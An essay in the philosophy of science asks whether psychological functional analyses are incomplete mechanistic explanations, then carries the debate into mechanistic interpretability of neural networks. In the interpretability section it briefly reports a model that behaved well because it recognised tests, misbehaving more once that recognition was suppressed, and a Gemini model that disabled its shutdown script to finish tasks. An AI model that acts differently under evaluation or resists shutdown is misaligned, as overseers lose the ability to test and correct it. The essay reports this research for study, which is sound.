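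A commenter on Piccinini's post *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches* doubted that a task analysis explains nothing without describing the system's parts. The commenter cited Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's work on puzzles in which the solver must replace letters with digits to make a sum correct. According to the commenter, their model predicts how people tackle these puzzles with about 90% accuracy, which the commenter thought was unlikely to be a coincidence. The commenter allowed that such a model might still be a sketch, but denied that it merely summarises behaviour.

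An analysis by internal states explains what a system does by the states it is in. Suppose a drinks machine sells a can for two coins. On this analysis, the first coin puts the machine into a "one coin in" state, in which another coin releases a can. Piccinini and Craver hold that such a state must be a state of the system's components. Here it might be the position of a lever or the charge in a memory chip. If nothing inside the machine changed when the first coin dropped, "one coin in" would only describe what had happened to the machine, and the explanation would amount to the rule that two coins buy a can. Piccinini and Craver argue that an analysis with no commitments about components cannot be distinguished from a model that merely predicts correctly.

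The 2022 article *Psychology and Neuroscience*, which is sympathetic to Piccinini and Craver, uses this point to reject part of their claim. A capacity lasts while states come and go. The drinks machine can sell cans even when nobody has put a coin in it, so explaining this capacity requires the machine's components as well as their states. Beliefs and desires instead explain particular actions. For example, someone waved because she wanted to greet a friend and believed that the friend would see her. On this view, explanations by internal states don't explain capacities, so they cannot be sketches of the mechanisms that do. The article also denies that task analyses are mechanism sketches, because they assign the simpler capacities to the whole system, while mechanistic explanations assign them to its parts.

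That leaves box-and-arrow models, or "boxologies", which identify components by their functions and show how information passes between them. A model of face recognition might include a box that stores representations of familiar faces, and a neuroscientist might say that part of the fusiform face area, a region on the underside of the brain, does the storing. These models fit the sketch view best, since each box already stands for a component and only its structure is missing. Piccinini and Craver think we should want the structure because different models may fit the same behaviour. A model with one store of faces and a model with separate stores for friends and celebrities might make all the same predictions, though at most one describes the components correctly.

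They reason the same way about all three forms. Psychologists test their theories against behaviour, and theories that posit different inner workings can predict all the same behaviour. Piccinini and Craver infer that, without evidence about components, psychologists cannot tell a theory that describes the system from one that only predicts what it does. This inference depends on the claim that behavioural evidence cannot settle which kind of theory they have, but the phonological loop experiments that Weiskopf cites suggest that it can settle at least a good deal.

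### From a sketch to a kind of explanation

Piccinini and Craver's main argument is short:

1. Psychologists explain capacities by functional analysis.
2. Functional analyses are mechanism sketches.
3. Mechanism sketches are incomplete mechanistic explanations.
4. Therefore, psychologists' explanations of capacities are mechanistic.

Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Even if adding structural detail turns a functional analysis into a mechanistic explanation, it doesn't follow that the two are the same kind of thing, just as a poem isn't an unfinished song merely because adding a tune would turn it into one.

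Rumana therefore rebuilds the argument around a premise that says when two explanations are of the same kind:

1. Functional analyses and mechanistic explanations represent the same kind of dependencies, that is, the same kind of things on which a behaviour depends.
2. Two explanations belong to the same kind if they represent the same kind of dependencies.
3. Therefore, functional analyses and mechanistic explanations belong to the same kind.

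The second premise has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, given here, representing the same dependencies is one way for two explanations to be of the same kind, and there may be others, such as sharing a mathematical form or a guiding metaphor. The stronger version replaces "if" with "if and only if", so that only what an explanation represents determines its kind, at least for the kinds we should care about. Rumana thinks that Piccinini and Craver hold the stronger version, and traces it to the idea that a model gets its power to explain from the real dependencies it represents. She finds this idea attractive but controversial, and uses the weaker premise because it is enough for the conclusion.

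The weaker premise makes the argument easier to accept but its conclusion less damaging to Fodor and Cummins. They could agree that both kinds of explanation represent the same dependencies and still hold that the two kinds are distinct in some other respect that matters to psychologists. Piccinini and Craver need the stronger premise to rule this out.

The first premise is also open to challenge, because functional analyses leave out the objects that take part in the activities they describe. Piccinini and Craver answer that activities and objects cannot exist without each other, since every activity is the activity of something. Their critics accept this but deny that a description of an activity is incomplete if it leaves out the objects. For example, a waltz needs dancers, but we can write down its steps without saying who dances it.

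Rumana replies by narrowing the argument. She exempts explanations of types of behaviour that different systems share, and also contrastive explanations, which explain why one thing happened rather than another. Her example is an experiment by Saul Sternberg (1969), which the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro used against Piccinini and Craver. Participants studied a list of numbers, waited, saw a test number, and pulled one of two levers to show whether it had been on the list. They took equally long either way. If they had stopped searching as soon as they found a match, they would have been faster on average when there was one. Sternberg concluded that they compared the test number with every number on the list before answering. This explains why the two response times were equal rather than different, and naming the cells that made the comparisons would not improve the explanation.

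According to Rumana, the argument still applies only to the full explanation of a single event, such as one participant's response on one trial, including everything that made a difference to it. Both the activities and the objects are relevant to such an explanation, and she thinks the argument succeeds here unless functional analysis also depends on something outside the organism, such as the task. But explanations of this kind are a small part of what psychologists do. Sternberg, like most people who run memory experiments, was not trying to account for every feature of one pull of a lever. The narrowed argument is more defensible than the original, but it no longer supports the claim that psychological explanation in general is mechanistic.

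### No distinctness, integration and subordination

Even if functional and mechanistic explanations are of the same kind, it doesn't follow that functional explanations are unfinished mechanistic ones. Barberis (2013), in *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, separates three theses that Piccinini and Craver combine. The first, No Distinctness, is that functional analysis and mechanistic explanation are of the same kind. The second, Integration, is that they are of the same kind because functional analysis is a kind of mechanistic explanation. The third, Subordination, is that functional analyses are unsatisfactory as they stand because they are only sketches.

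Barberis accepts No Distinctness in a minimal sense. Functional and mechanistic explanations both use models, which are simplified representations of how a system would behave if certain things about it were different. But explanations that appeal to laws of nature can also use models, and nobody concludes from this that they are mechanistic. No Distinctness in this sense is therefore compatible with autonomy.

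Integration is harder to defend, because a purely functional model leaves out the structural components that a mechanistic explanation must identify. Barberis therefore thinks Integration is best understood as the claim that functional analysts and mechanists share the same standards. Both want models that are well supported and describe the system in full. Subordination then follows, because functional analyses describe the system less fully.

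His objection is that modellers also value generality, which conflicts with precision. A model of a synapse with a gap of exactly 20 nanometres between the cells applies to fewer possible synapses than one that specifies only a narrow gap. The same holds whenever a more precise description picks out only some of the models that a vaguer one allows. If mechanists value generality, they should accept that modellers may reasonably give up detail to cover more systems, and Subordination is false. If they don't value it, they and the functional analysts have different standards, and Integration is false.

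Boone and Piccinini, in *Mechanistic Abstraction*, in effect take the first option. They argue that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation leaves things out, because it has to pick out the components, causal powers and relations that produce a general phenomenon. A mechanist who accepts this can value generality and keep Integration, but has to give up the simple form of Subordination. To show that a functional analysis is unsatisfactory, mechanists have to show that it omits something relevant to the phenomenon, not merely that it omits detail.

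### What psychologists do and what they ought to do

The main objection in *Psychology and Neuroscience* is that Piccinini and Craver's argument doesn't establish their premise that functional analyses are mechanism sketches. The premise is about what psychologists are doing, but the argument, that analyses without support from neuroscience don't explain, shows at most that psychologists ought to produce sketches. Similarly, showing that recipes ought to give weights instead of cups wouldn't show that cooks who write "a cup of flour" mean a weight.

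The objection depends on what makes something a mechanism sketch. If a sketch must contain some neural terms along with its gaps, a typical box-and-arrow model isn't one, because it contains no neural terms. The article therefore proposes that a model is a sketch if the people who use it intend its placeholder words to refer to structures in the brain. But if we also define functional analyses by intentions, as attempts to refer to functional states and not to neural structures, then no model can be both. The thesis would have to be that there are only mechanism sketches and no functional analyses, which is a bold claim that needs evidence about what psychologists intend.

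A defender could argue that functional analyses are mechanism sketches because this would best explain their explanatory success in psychology. But only some functional analyses explain well, so the argument would support the claim only for those. It also differs from what Piccinini and Craver wrote, since they offered a choice between a mechanistic explanation and no explanation.

A better reply is to give up the definition by intentions. When Mendel inferred from his pea plants that parents pass on discrete factors, he gave an incomplete description of something that biologists later identified, and it would have been incomplete whatever he meant by "factor". Similarly, a box that stands for a store of faces may describe some structure in the brain even if the psychologist who drew it has no interest in brains. The article allows that functional terms may refer in this way, but objects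 that we would then be discussing correct explanations and not psychology as people practise it. That objection is correct, and it damages Piccinini and Craver's claim about the discipline. It matters much less to whether a correct functional analysis is a placeholder, because that question was never about psychologists' intentions.

### Models that divide the system differently

Piccinini and Craver say that filling in the missing structure will integrate psychology with neuroscience "seamlessly". The philosopher Catherine Stinson replied in 2016 that psychologists' models don't develop this way, and supported her claim by comparing two histories.

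The study of sodium channels, the pores that let sodium ions into nerve cells, is one example. Diagrams from around 1980 included a "gate" that opened and closed the pore, but researchers knew so little about it that one textbook drew it with a dotted outline and put its name in quotation marks. Biologists then proposed specific ways gates might work, and a later textbook showed twelve, including gates that swing, pinch shut or slide. Researchers found that one of the channel's two gates works like a ball on a chain that plugs the pore. The early diagrams were sketches in Piccinini and Craver's sense, and later research supplied some of the missing details, as they would expect.

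The other is the study of attention. Donald Broadbent published a model in 1958 to explain how people can follow a message in one ear while hearing a different one in the other. In the model, a filter lets one stream of information through and blocks the rest. But people often notice their own name in the stream they are ignoring, so in 1960 Anne Treisman changed the filter to one that weakens the other streams without blocking them. In 1977 Richard Shiffrin and Walter Schneider added a second route for deliberate processing alongside the automatic one. The model became more detailed and successful, but none of these changes made it more specific about what the filter physically was. Stinson points out that nobody listed physical ways the filter might work, such as by pinching or swinging. Psychologists in many other fields nevertheless relied on the model as an explanation.

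This case is weaker than it looks because for most of that period researchers had few ways of studying attention in a living human brain. Once brain imaging was available, Schneider tried to match the components of a later version of the model to brain regions. The history up to 1977 shows that psychologists can improve a model without structural detail, but not that they would have ignored such detail if they had had it.

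Stinson's other case, memory, is better evidence, because here neuroscientists did produce relevant findings. Psychologists divide memory into encoding, storage and retrieval, and separate short-term from long-term memory. A patient known as HM could no longer form new lasting memories of events after an operation removed much of his hippocampus, so researchers looked for these functions there. Recordings from rats instead revealed cells that respond to the animal's location. Other studies suggested that encoding and retrieval are not clearly separate in the brain, and that short-term and long-term memory use the same areas. Piccinini and Craver had written that if brain research forces us to merge, split or drop any of these capacities, the functional analysis of memory will have to change. Stinson observes that psychologists have kept it, and still use it in textbooks, experiments and advice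 on helping psychiatric patients remember their treatment.

She concludes that the two sciences will fit together like a much-patched garment, with overlaps and holes, and that psychologists need not give up a good model just because its components don't match the divisions in the brain. She thinks such a model can still be mechanistic, because a mechanism can include causes that are not localised parts. On her view, a cognitive model can therefore describe a mechanism without being a sketch of a neural one.

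A mechanist can answer that a model may be useful and still be wrong, as when sailors navigate as if the stars moved round the Earth. And if Piccinini and Craver are making a claim about what psychologists ought to do, the fact that psychologists don't do it doesn't refute the claim. These are fair replies, but the evidence from memory doesn't show that the psychologists' model is wrong either. One region can carry out two operations, just as one computer chip can both read and write a file, so shared brain areas leave open whether encoding and retrieval are different processes. Neuroscientific findings would count more heavily against the model if they showed that the brain does the same thing in encoding and retrieval.

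### How much the word "mechanism" has to cover

If we allow Stinson's broad use of "mechanism", the sketch view is easier to defend but less informative. On the strict definition that Weiskopf prefers, not all functional analyses are mechanism sketches. On a loose definition, any organised set of causes is a mechanism, so the sketch view is true, but Fodor and Cummins have no reason to deny it.

David Barrett (2014) grants that a functional analysis assumes that something carries out each function, just as a description of a production line assumes that there is a place on the line for each job. But he objects that if this were enough to make an analysis a mechanism sketch, everyone would be a mechanist. Rosenberg (2018) similarly suspects that mechanists protect their claims by keeping them vague. Eric Hochstein thinks the two sides often disagree about what it takes for a model to represent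 a mechanism. A model might have to show a system as made up of interacting parts, or it might only have to give us information about a system that in fact has such parts, as even a table of response times might do.

Piccinini and Craver can avoid both problems with their notion of direct constraint. On this reading, a functional analysis is a sketch if discoveries about the parts could show that it is wrong. This reading isn't trivial, because Cummins claimed in 1983 that some analyses put no constraints on a system's parts. It isn't too strict either, because it allows the parts to be scattered across the brain.

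But defenders of autonomy can accept direct constraint, as Weiskopf does, and still deny that the model is unfinished. De Vivo agrees with Piccinini and Craver that functional analysis is not a distinct kind of explanation, but argues that it can still be autonomous. He holds that an explanation is autonomous if it answers the question the psychologist asked, and that facts about a system's parts may limit what the system can do without being relevant to that question. Piccinini and Craver have a good case against psychologists who would ignore the brain altogether, but direct constraint does not imply that a functional analysis lacks something it ought to have.

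### Piccinini's later view

Piccinini gives a fuller account of how psychological and neural descriptions are related in his 2020 book *Neurocognitive Mechanisms*, summarized in Piccinini (2022). He argues that no level of a system is more fundamental than another. A higher level, such as a capacity to reason, is an aspect of the lower level that stays the same through some changes in the components. For example, if a few nerve cells die and a person's memories survive, then having those memories is an aspect of the brain that didn't depend on those cells. The same higher-level property can be an aspect of many different lower-level mechanisms, which is how Piccinini accounts for multiple realization.

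He doesn't think this equality of levels makes psychology autonomous. In the blog post *Composition, Realization, and Constitutive Explanation*, he argues that to understand a higher level we need to know which aspect of the lower level it is and how the lower level explains it. To understand a complex system, we have to find its mechanisms at every level and put them together. So he still thinks mechanistic explanations are the deepest, but his reason is no longer open to the charge of treating neurons as more real than thoughts.

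Piccinini is also more generous to sketches than he was in 2011, when he treated a functional analysis as either a form of mechanistic explanation or no explanation. Some psychologists use Bayesian models, which treat perception as a calculation that combines what a person already expects with sensory evidence. According to a review of *Neurocognitive Mechanisms*, Piccinini allows that such a model may be a mechanism sketch and so "somewhat explanatory". He adds that we would gain "further explanatory depth" by identifying the components and showing how their organised functions make up the phenomenon.

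The reviewer asks why Piccinini is still so opposed to traditional cognitive science if the purely psychological theories it produces can explain to some extent. Piccinini can reply that psychologists who stop at such theories explain less deeply than they could. But he would then concede much of what Weiskopf means by explanatory autonomy, because a psychologist who knows nothing about the components could explain something. Piccinini would still deny that the explanation is complete, but he can no longer defend this by saying that the only alternative to a complete explanation is a model that merely predicts.

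## The same two views in research on neural networks

Researchers who study AI systems have the same dispute, and several of them cite Piccinini and Craver. Some think researchers must look inside a network to explain its behaviour. Others think a higher-level description can be a good explanation even if nobody matches it with the network's parts. We need to know what a network's parts are before we can judge what would complete such a description.

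### What counts as structure in a network

Structural detail about a brain includes the location and shape of its cells, but a unit in a neural network has neither. In the three-unit network that outputs the larger of two numbers, unit A is a pair of weights and a rule for using them, and a computer may store those weights in a different place each time it runs the network. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, point out that in many image-recognition networks, units that detect the same pattern in different parts of a picture share one set of weights. A diagram of such a network shows separate connections for each of these units, although the computer stores the shared weights only once.

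The weight-level description therefore already abstracts from the hardware. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), asks whether this disqualifies networks as mechanisms. Craver holds that a complete mechanistic explanation includes every causally relevant part. But computers usually run a network by multiplying large tables of numbers, without a physical part for each unit. The exceptions are some neuromorphic chips, which imitate the layout of a nervous system. On Craver's standard, a complete account of a network run on an ordinary computer would also have to describe the computer.

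Rabiza gives two reasons to treat networks as mechanisms anyway. The first is that a network's description limits which machines can run it. The machine must have enough independently variable states to hold the numbers and must reliably tell these states apart. An electronic, mechanical or magnetic device could meet these conditions. Rabiza concludes that an account of a network's workings is what Piccinini and Craver call a mechanism sketch, a description that deliberately leaves out some structural detail. He thinks the missing detail matters only in special cases, as when a self-driving car's processor is too slow at recognising images.

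The second reason comes from Piccinini's 2015 work on computation. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer with a tape and a device that reads and writes on it. It exists only as a mathematical definition, but it has parts with functions and an organisation, and these explain what it computes. Rabiza thinks the same is true of networks. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the definition of a Turing machine arranges its parts spatially, with the device moving along the tape one square at a time, while a network's definition includes only which units feed into which.

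In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) assign a network's multiplications, and the hardware that performs them, to Marr's third level. They write that we know "essentially all there is to know formally" about this level. Researchers can also change any activation and repeat any experiment exactly, but they lack explanations at the two higher levels.

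Rabiza applies Piccinini and Craver's thesis to networks but doesn't spell out how these points affect it, so what follows is an inference. Suppose structural detail means physical facts such as size, shape and place. Then the weight-level description is itself a functional analysis, and only facts about chips could complete it. But learning which transistors held the weights would not help us understand why the three-unit network outputs the larger number. The explanation would stay the same if we moved the network to another computer with different transistors. On this reading, networks are a good example for Fodor and Cummins. A mechanist can reply that an explanation needs only relevant details and that the transistors are irrelevant. A defender of autonomy can then ask whether the weights are relevant to every question about a network.

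If structural detail instead means units, weights and connections, an algorithmic description is a sketch until someone shows which weights carry out which steps. Interpretability researchers usually think this way. But unlike a psychologist who draws a box for stored faces without knowing the structure behind it, they have the whole structure from the start and lack the functions. Completing the sketch therefore mostly means finding out which groups of weights do something identifiable and what they do, which requires more functional analysis as well as structural detail.

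### The case for looking inside

Kästner and Crook argue that testing a network's behaviour is not enough to understand it. Their example is CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures from the internet with their accompanying text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified it as a phone. Nobody would have expected this from ordinary reliability tests. Researchers who studied the model's insides found units that respond to both pictures and written words, which made the mistake easy to explain and to predict in new cases.

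Anyone could have found CLIP's mistake without looking inside the model, by writing a label for an apple and showing CLIP a picture of the two together. But Kästner and Crook argue that nobody can test every possible picture, so knowing how CLIP works inside helps to show which failures to look for. They add that a method which highlights the label as the part of the picture that influenced CLIP doesn't explain why CLIP relied on it. The case is therefore good evidence that a behavioural description can leave an important question open, but it doesn't show that an algorithmic description would do so too.

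Their main case is a study of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, by Chris Olah and colleagues. The researchers sorted the units in the first five convolutional layers into families by what each responds to, such as lines, colour contrasts or curves. They then traced the connections back from the curve detectors to the input. Early units respond to simple edges, later ones combine these into lines and rough curves, and the curve detectors combine those. To check the rival explanation that the curve detectors respond to particular curved objects rather than to curves, the researchers tested them on artificial images and found that changing the colour or fill of a curve made no difference.

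Finally, one of them set the weights of an empty network by hand so that it followed the same steps. Its curve detectors responded to test images much as the trained ones did. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, which a wrong account would probably have failed. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters (weights and similar learned numbers), but the researchers could describe its algorithm in a few sentences.

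Kästner and Crook say that relatively abstract descriptions will sometimes be enough, depending on what people need the explanation for, so an explanation doesn't have to account for every weight. Rabiza similarly thinks that developers may need details that would only confuse the public. Both papers argue against stopping at a behavioural description, but they allow an algorithmic description that leaves out much of the lower-level detail.

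Ayonrinde and Jaburi have a stricter standard. They think a network that does well on unseen data contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, namely the computations that lead from its input to its output. An explanation is "behaviourally faithful" if it gives the same outputs as the network, and "explanatorily faithful" if its intermediate steps also match the network's. For example, we could claim that the three-unit network adds half the sum of its two inputs to half the distance between them. For the inputs 7 and 4 this gives 5.5 + 1.5 = 7, and it matches the network's output for every other pair too. But the network's intermediate values are 3, 4 and 0, so the claim is behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful.

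They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that meet four conditions:

| Condition | What the explanation must do | What this excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | Explain the network itself | Explanations of the larger product, such as how it chooses among likely next words or uses other software |
| Ontic | Refer to real entities in the network | Useful idealisations that may match nothing in it |
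| Causal-mechanistic | Give a continuous chain of steps from cause to effect | Correlations, purposes and general laws |
| Falsifiable | Make predictions that tests could contradict | Accounts that fit any result |

The second condition would rule out something like the infinitely fast links in JIM, the model of object recognition Weiskopf discusses. The third rules out explaining a network's behaviour by the purpose it serves, or by a law of the kind Fodor thought psychologists discover. An algorithmic description can qualify only if researchers can locate its steps in the network's layers. Piccinini and Craver made nearly the same demand of task analyses when they required specific components, or configurations of components, to exercise the simpler capacities.

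A definition of a research field can't show that explanations outside it are defective, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't claim that it does. They say that other kinds of interpretability are useful too. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), counts an appeal to general laws as a virtue in an explanation, though not a required one. It also gives a reason to doubt that a network's weights will settle disputes. Two groups of researchers studied networks trained on the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms that cannot both be right, although each explanation appeared valid.

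### The case for explaining from a higher level

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that the search for mechanisms rests on a mistake about what kind of thing a network is. They compare networks to the weather and the mind, complex systems with huge numbers of weakly connected parts. Meteorologists don't track single molecules, and few psychologists explain what someone did by adding up each neuron's contribution.

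Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that any short explanation of an advanced model will leave out a great deal. The model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, it should be possible to compress the model into something far smaller. A short explanation will also leave out the rare cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and they think these cases matter most for safety.

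This is a strong argument against a short explanation of a whole network, but a weaker one against a short explanation of one capacity, since the account of the curve detectors is both short and well tested. Detecting curves may be an unusually easy case, though. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months looking for the units responsible for one task in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers found a group of units that seemed to be involved, but the group did worse when they slightly changed the format of the task, so their account was incomplete even for that one capacity.

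Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which studies a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. Researchers look for a pattern of activity across many units that goes with a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken the pattern to change what the model does. Kästner and Crook count this as a form of mechanistic interpretability, so the disagreement is partly about the name and partly about whether an explanation has to describe a system's small parts. Hendrycks and Hiscott's position resembles Weiskopf's view that the phonological loop is real because experimenters can manipulate it, whatever it consists of.

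They also point out that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, and infer that we learn much less from single components than from how they are organised. A mechanist can accept this, because mechanistic explanations also describe organisation.

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion after trying the other approach. At the end of 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team announced that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, extra networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a long list. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as legal language or Hebrew text. The team found these features useful for discovering unexpected things inside models, but its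 prediction that classifiers built from them would cope better with unfamiliar data turned out to be mostly false. In a talk on the change of direction, Nanda argued for judging research by "proxy tasks", measurable tests that stand in for a safety goal.

The team's leading example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had fallen to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in them. Researchers compared the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with recognising tests. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The team stresses that the researchers' understanding of what was going on inside the model was highly incomplete but sufficient.

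This example supports a claim about usefulness, which is different from the claim that functional descriptions can explain. A doctor can relieve a headache with aspirin without knowing how aspirin works, but that doesn't explain the headache. The team's work on a Gemini model is closer to an explanation. The model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished its tasks. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it, and found that it always complied once the prompt made clear that shutdown came first. They explained the behaviour without studying the model's weights or activations, and their explanation predicted what would change it.

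Other researchers hope to explain networks by laws. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a theory they call "learning mechanics" is emerging. It deals with the training process and mainly describes aggregate statistics, much as the gas laws relate the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking each molecule. Scaling laws, for example, relate a network's performance to quantities such as its size and the amount of training data. The paper also covers idealised networks simple enough to solve exactly, and behaviours that recur across very different networks.

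Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition would exclude such laws from mechanistic interpretability, and Simon and colleagues would not object. They describe mechanistic interpretability as the biology of deep learning and their own theory as its physics, and expect each to help the other. The two fields mostly explain different things. We may be able to use a scaling law to predict how much a network's errors will fall if we double its training data, but it won't explain how the network adds two numbers.

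The programme supports Fodor less than it first seems to. Simon and colleagues do want to leave out detail, and they compare a theory that included everything to a map as large as the world. But they also want to derive their laws eventually from a basic description of how training changes the weights, and would keep unexplained assumptions only as temporary tools. Fodor thought the laws of psychology needed no such derivation from a lower level. Simon and colleagues are closer to physicists who use the gas laws and also want to derive them from the motion of molecules.

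### Behaviour as evidence about mechanisms

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, call the contrast between mechanistic and behavioural research "at best, misleading", and cite Piccinini and Craver in support. Researchers have to know what a network does before they can look for the mechanism that does it, and its behaviour then limits which mechanisms are possible. Williams and colleagues recommend experiments on unusual inputs, on the ways a network breaks down, and on the patterns of error that a particular algorithm would produce. For example, someone who adds by counting up will take longer when the second number is larger, and someone who adds in columns will tend to make mistakes in carrying.

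This is a sensible use of Piccinini and Craver, who also thought that psychologists' sketches help neuroscientists find mechanisms. But it concerns how researchers discover mechanisms, so one can accept it and still disagree about whether an incomplete sketch explains anything.

Williams and colleagues' second argument, which bears more directly on that question, is that a network has no single correct division into parts. With sparse autoencoders, researchers choose how many features to look for, and when they ask for more, one broad feature often splits into several narrow ones. Many researchers treat this as a sign that they haven't yet found the true features. Williams and colleagues answer that biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which of these are the true parts of an animal. They think researchers should judge a division by how well it helps them understand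 causes, predict behaviour and intervene. They add that research on causal abstraction, a formal relation between high-level and low-level descriptions of a network, fits this view.

If they are right, a description can't be a placeholder merely because a finer one exists, since there will nearly always be a finer one. It could still be a placeholder for a particular purpose. Someone who wants to know whether a model will lie may need a finer description than someone who wants to know what language it is using. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that how much precision an explanation needs depends on what people want to do with it, but they argue that there is only one ideal explanation for it to approximate.

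Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, are more sceptical about what researchers find inside networks. They regard features, circuits and graphs as simplified substitutes for the model, and warn that researchers often supply the concepts themselves and then mistake them for the model's own. They think an explanation should let people check and change what a system does. In one of their examples, a clinic adds up points for a patient's symptoms and test results, and sends anyone with at least 2 points to a heart specialist the same day. When a positive blood test raises a patient's score from 1.5 to 2.5, the nurse can see exactly what changed the decision, whereas a chatbot asked to explain such a change gives plausible reasons that commit it to nothing definite.

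The warning is reasonable, but researchers can address it by intervening, as Olah and colleagues did when they rebuilt the curve detectors. The clinic example doesn't favour behavioural descriptions either, because the scoring rule describes the system's behaviour and is also its complete algorithm, so the nurse lacks only the hardware details that a mechanist could ask for.

### How much researchers have explained

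In 2025 Anthropic researchers published attribution graphs for one of the company's language models. Each graph covers a single prompt and shows which features were active and how strongly each one contributed to other features and to the output. The researchers drew the graphs by replacing part of the model with an approximation whose features are easier to interpret. They reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

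Google DeepMind's team gave several reasons why nearly complete reverse-engineering still seemed "far out of reach". Models store many features in overlapping groups of units. Sparse autoencoders leave an approximation error that shows no sign of going away. When researchers switch off one component, others may compensate, which obscures what the first one did. Models also increasingly work over long conversations and use other software, which makes their algorithms more complicated.

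*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post by a researcher at OpenAI, defends the original goal but concedes that it is far off. According to the post, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures of success that researchers can think of, so they have to use weaker ones, on which they have made progress. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour of a small language model with a circuit of more than two dozen 64-channel attention heads, the components that move information between words. OpenAI's researchers have since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and units. But they did this in new models trained to have simpler circuits, so the result doesn't show that existing models contain circuits this simple.

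The post argues that the effort is still worthwhile, because people who know why a safety method works have a better idea of when it will fail. A commenter replied that no one could fully understand a large model, since models take on much of the world's detail, which is more than a person can hold in mind. The commenter added that someone who settles for good but incomplete answers is already doing something close to pragmatic interpretability.

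In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still list incompleteness among the open problems. They warn that as models grow, our understanding of how they work may fall further behind what they can do.

When attribution graphs fail to explain a prompt, the tools may be too crude, in which case better ones will complete more of the sketches. Or the model may have no algorithm for that prompt that a person could follow, as Hendrycks and Hiscott suspect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that mechanistic interpretability depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise. They call this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. If it is false for some capacities, a higher-level description may be the only explanation of them that people can use.

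## Does leaving out structure make an explanation incomplete?

An explanation may be incomplete even if it is the only one people can use. Piccinini and Craver think a functional analysis is always incomplete because it leaves out the parts that carry out the functions. Lawrence Shapiro disagrees, citing Saul Sternberg's memory experiment, whose results Sternberg explained without mentioning any part of the brain.

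### Searching a list in memory

Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, wanted to know how people retrieve something they have just memorised. On each trial of his first experiment, a participant saw between one and six different digits, one at a time, for 1.2 seconds each. After a two-second delay and a warning signal, a test digit appeared. The participant pulled one lever if it had been in the series and another if it had not. The eight participants whose data he reported pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3% of trials. Because he could learn little from so few mistakes, he studied how long they took to respond.

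On average, each extra digit in the series added about 38 milliseconds to the response. A straight line accounted for 99.4% of the variance in the average response times, and extending it back to a series of no digits gave about 397 milliseconds. Sternberg took this to be the time taken by steps that don't depend on the length of the series, such as perceiving the test digit and pulling the lever.

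He inferred that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one after another. If the test digit isn't in the series, they have to make every comparison before they can say "no". If it is, they could stop as soon as they found it. For a series of *s* digits, they would then need (*s* + 1)/2 comparisons on average, so the time for "yes" answers would rise only half as steeply as the time for "no" answers. With 397 milliseconds for everything else and 38 for each comparison, the average times in milliseconds would be:

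| Digits in the series | "No" | "Yes", if people check every digit | "Yes", if people stop at a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 473 | 473 | 454 |
| 4 | 549 | 549 | 492 |
| 6 | 625 | 625 | 530 |

Sternberg found that the times for "yes" and "no" rose almost equally steeply. For series of two to six digits, the slopes differed by about 3 milliseconds per digit, which could easily be chance. For series of one digit, however, participants said "yes" about 50 milliseconds faster than "no". In a second experiment, participants kept the same set of one, two or four digits in mind for many trials. The slope was again about 38 milliseconds per digit, and the "yes" advantage for one digit disappeared. Sternberg concluded that people go through the whole list even after they have found a match.

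He admitted that this looks wasteful, but suggested why it might not be. If finding out whether a match has occurred is slow, and people can't do it while they are comparing digits, it would be quicker to finish the list and check once than to stop and check after every digit.

Corbin and Marquer (2008), in *Effect of a simple experimental control*, note that other psychologists later replicated and generalised Sternberg's results. Some processes that don't compare the digits one by one can also produce response times that rise with the length of the list, so his conclusion may be wrong. But Shapiro's argument requires only that the conclusion, if true, would completely answer Sternberg's question.

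### What facts about neurons would add

Shapiro's *Mechanism or Bust* (2017) uses Sternberg's 1969 account of this research against Piccinini and Craver. According to Rumana, Shapiro thinks it is enough to say that people check every digit before they respond, without saying what in them does the checking. Rumana tried to think of something that structural facts would add and couldn't. She describes Sternberg's finding as equal response times for "yes" and "no", but his inference depends on equal slopes. If people were always 40 milliseconds slower to say "no", the slopes would still show that they search the whole list.

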